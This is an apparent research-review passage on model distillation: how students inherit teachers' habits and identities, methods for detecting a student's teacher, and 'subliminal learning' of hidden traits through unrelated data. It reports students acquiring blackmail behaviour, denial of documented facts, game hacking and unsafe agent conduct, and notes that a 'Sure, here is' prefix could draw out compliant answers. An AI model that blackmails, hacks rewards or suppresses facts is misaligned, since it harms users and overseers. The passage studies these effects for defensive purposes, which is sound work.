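*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. Each student's reasoning and answers were typically about as long as its teacher's. Kimi K3, the strongest teacher on the paper's main test, produced the weakest student. When a user mentioned losing a screw, K3's student wrote less than half as much reasoning as another teacher's student.

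Agents copy their teachers' ways of working too. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter programming agent trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sessions. The agent used every type of action that Claude used, but relied on a few of them more heavily than Claude did. Following Claude more closely made little difference to its success, as its successful sessions shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use and its failed sessions 19.3%.

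A student may also identify itself as another company's model. If the training data contains "I am Gemma, made by Google", the student learns to answer that way when a user asks what it is. With two teachers, it may give either name. In December 2024, users noticed DeepSeek-V3 identifying itself as ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek-V3 was distilled from ChatGPT, because the web contains many ChatGPT conversations and any model trained on web text can pick up the name.

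A student may identify itself as its teacher, but this is easy to fix. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Arthur Conmy trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base on answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the student identified itself as Gemma. Conmy then removed every answer containing words such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and trained the student again, after which it no longer identified itself as Gemma. A developer with several teachers would need to filter out answers containing any of the teachers' names or their makers' names.

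### Tracing a student's teachers

Habits like these can show which teacher a student learned from. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that patterns in the parts of speech, such as a preference for adjective–noun–verb sequences, identify the teacher better than shared words and phrases, which are unreliable.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For each candidate teacher,

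score = average loss of the earlier checkpoint on the teacher's responses − average loss of the student on the same responses

For example, the earlier checkpoint might have a loss of 1.20 on teacher A's text and 0.80 on teacher B's, while the student has losses of 0.90 and 0.75. The student predicts B's text better only because that text is easier to predict. The score is the drop in loss, which is 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so training brought the student much closer to A.

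The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers trained, and training on only 32 examples left a detectable trace. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for seven publicly released students of R1. But when the researchers compared only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. The method is therefore much less useful for closed teachers that hide their reasoning. It was also harder to tell whether the true teacher was among the candidates at all, which the method did correctly for 13 of the 19 students.

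Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown. QwQ-32B appeared closest to R1. If it did learn from R1, a developer who combines these two popular teachers is using closely related models. R1 itself appeared close to OpenAI's o1 and to an early version of QwQ, which fits OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

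An outsider usually has only the student's text. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that compares that text with responses from candidate teachers. SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in each candidate's responses and ignores those that all the candidates use about equally. It then looks for a candidate that is unusually close to the student, allowing for how close that candidate is to the others.

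SCOUT identified R1 as the source of 12 public models that other groups had developed from R1's students, mostly by reinforcement learning. About 100 prompts were enough. Among 19 students tested straight after fine-tuning, it identified the teacher of 18 in mathematics and 15 in conversation, and it never selected a wrong teacher when the right one was missing from the list. However, adding close relatives of the teacher to the list sharply reduced its accuracy, and later fine-tuning on other text can erase the evidence, so failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer didn't use it.

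There is less evidence for students with several teachers. Rawat and colleagues assume a student has at most one teacher. Jang and colleagues examined Dream-7B, whose training data included responses from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its text moved closer to both teachers' patterns and remained closer in four later versions. But the researchers already knew which two teachers to look for, and finding both in a long list is harder. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences in a student's reasoning but can only partly separate the contributions of different teachers.

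### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and his co-authors showed that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from text that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The usual experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, such as "You love cats."
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers. It might continue 192, 437, 362 with 654, 823, 571.
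3. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it names the cat.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, and 87% of the time after fine-tuning with the smallest possible version of LoRA.

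### Why numbers can carry a preference

According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud's group also proved that if student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small enough step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss. This is true whatever data the student imitates.

The core of the argument is short. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. For a text x, let J(x) describe how much each output of the model changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by J(x)d, and a training step that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by

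student's change = c × Σₓ J(x)ᵀ J(x) d

where c is a small positive number. Multiplying by d shows whether the two changes point the same way:

d · (student's change) = c × Σₓ |J(x) d|²

A sum of squares can't be negative. So if d was a training step that lowered the teacher's loss on questions about cats, imitating the teacher on numbers can't raise the student's loss on those questions.

For example, a model might have only two parameters, a and b, where b determines how readily it names cats and a + b determines how readily it writes the number 7. Training the teacher to name cats raises b by 1, so the teacher also writes 7 more often. Training a student to imitate only the teacher's numbers raises a and b by 0.5 each, which gives the student half of the teacher's preference for cats. A different base model might store its preference for cats in a parameter that doesn't affect numbers,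 and then none of the preference would transfer.

The theorem doesn't specify how far the student will move, and it doesn't strictly cover the usual experiment, in which a system prompt gives the teacher a preference without changing its parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

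This also helps explain why transfer largely fails between different base models, which represent the same concept with different vectors. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the same prompts. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between base models.

### How fragile the effect is

Limiting how much a student can change, or giving it more data, doesn't protect it from picking up a teacher's preference. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this effect depends on particular LoRA settings and disappears when all the weights are trained. Feng and colleagues corrected this in November. The earlier experiments had used one learning rate for every size of LoRA, which put the smallest at a disadvantage. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest transferred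 the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning on 500,000 different number sequences also transferred it strongly.

A developer can easily miss a trait the student took from its teacher when testing. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student with a system prompt that said it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf, its teacher's favourite animal, 97.9% of the time, but with Qwen's standard prompt it did so 0.9% of the time. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

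### What this means for specialists from one checkpoint

Specialist teachers trained from the student's own checkpoint meet the main condition for subliminal learning. Their specialist training changes them, but that may not be enough to prevent it. Blank and colleagues found that vectors carried over between the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3, although they didn't train a student on the other version's text.

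Specialist teachers also usually give the student their full token probabilities, which pass on a hidden trait in fewer examples than text does. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), a few hundred examples with full probabilities were enough for the student to recover the direction of the teacher's change. The student recovered much less of it from the same number of examples with only the sampled tokens.

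The traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes students trained only on numbers written by a teacher that hacked a game. The students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes and won 43.2% of games. In another experiment, accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A programming specialist that learned to cheat on its tests during reinforcement learning could perhaps pass this habit on to a student through its answers to unrelated questions.

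In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students also picked up unsafe behaviour from the filtered work of teacher agents, including with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the cases the researchers examined closely, a simple word-counting program could perfectly separate the filtered text from the original model's text, because the biased teachers wrote much shorter plans. But this difference was in style and didn't reveal the unsafe behaviour.

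Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a teacher can also pass on a hidden preference when it only grades the student. They detected no transfer when the teacher was built on a different model from the student.

None of these studies combined several specialists with different hidden traits. In the nearest experiment, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) replaced part of a biased teacher's numbers with numbers from the same model without the biasing prompt. The student's preference weakened as the share of biased numbers fell. Using many specialists might dilute each one's traits in the same way, unless they all picked up the same trait in training.

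### Traits that pass between unrelated models

Teachers unrelated to the student pose little risk of subliminal learning through numbers, but they can pass on hidden preferences through ordinary prose. In an experiment called phantom transfer, teachers with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests, and the researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Follow-up work found that the remaining answers contained subtle clues that people and language models could often spot.

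Conmy looked for more worrying traits, using 20,000 general prompts and students from different model families than their teachers. One test for blackmail puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it finds evidence of an executive's affair that it could use as leverage. A test for censorship measures how often the model denies documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

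| | Blackmail | Denying documented facts about China |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 4 31B: about 100% | Qwen3.5-9B: about 44% |
| Student before training | Nemotron 3 Super: about 5% | Llama-3.2-3B: about 1% |
| After training on the teacher's answers | 25.8% | over 30% |
| After removing answers on related subjects | 26.2% | about 35% |
| With another teacher's answers on related subjects | 8.7% | about 5% |

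Removing the relevant answers had no effect in either case. Only four of the 20,000 examples concerned sensitive Chinese subjects, so the student must have learned to deny these facts from answers about something else, though nobody has yet established how. Such traits don't always transfer, since a smaller Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers did not learn to blackmail.

Conmy also tested whether a student takes on a teacher's traits because it has learned to identify as that teacher. Gemma 3 often expresses despair when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, and its student did too, though more mildly. After Gemma's name was removed from the data, the student stopped calling itself Gemma but expressed just as much despair.

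### When teachers follow different policies

The last row of the table comes from students with two teachers. For blackmail, Qwen3.5-9B rewrote the answers to the 844 prompts involving role-play, and Gemma's answers to the rest were unchanged. For China, Gemma 3 answered 660 extra prompts on the subject, and Qwen's answers made up about 97% of the data. When Qwen answered the extra prompts as well, the student denied the facts 48% of the time.

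Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found the same pattern earlier with a larger model. The researchers trained a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or a mixture of QwQ-32B and R1. Only Gemini's answers taught the student to blackmail in the test and to doubt that the year was 2026.

When the researchers chose at random whether Gemini or the other teachers answered each prompt, the student's doubts about the date increased steadily with Gemini's share of the data, while blackmail appeared with only a small share. Most of the difference came from 5–10% of the prompts, which mentioned dates in the case of the doubts and involved role-play in the case of blackmail. The student had the trait when Gemini answered these prompts, even if the other teachers answered everything else, and the trait largely disappeared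 when the other teachers answered them. Leaving these prompts out had almost no effect.

This fits the theory of pooling, in which the student learns to follow different teachers in different contexts. If no teacher covers a context, the student presumably relies on what it learned from similar prompts. A developer who routes questions to teachers by subject is therefore also deciding whose conduct the student will follow in each kind of situation, and should do so deliberately.

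### Refusals and other safeguards

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are dangerous because they are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build into their own models, but it gives no measurements. The OpenThoughts student also became less safe after training on data without safety examples. It learned from an open model, so the loss of safety did not depend on the distillation being illicit.

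A student can learn its teacher's behaviour through distillation, as the blackmail and censorship experiments show. It is more likely to learn the teacher's refusals if the developer collects answers to harmful requests as well as to maths problems. A company that wants only a rival's skills has little reason to collect answers to harmful requests, and may prefer its own policy on what to refuse. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

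None of the experiments here pooled responses from a teacher that refuses a harmful request and one that complies with it, so the following prediction is theoretical. If teacher A refuses 90% of such requests and teacher B refuses 30%, an equal pool contains 60% refusals. A student trained on that pool should refuse nearly every time at low temperature. But among the responses that begin by complying, B's outnumber A's by seven to one, so a user who can get the student to start with "Sure, here is" will mostly get what B would have written next.

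Filtering the responses can make this worse. A filter that keeps only responses that carry out the request will discard every refusal from both teachers, so the student will see only examples of complying.

The safest approach is to apply one policy to the whole dataset. One trusted teacher can answer all the harmful and sensitive prompts, as Reflection had its alignment expert score all the safety tasks. If a teacher behaves badly, the developer should replace its answers instead of deleting them. The developer should also run the same tests of refusals and honesty on the student before and after training, using both the system prompt from training and others, because a trait may appear with only one of them.
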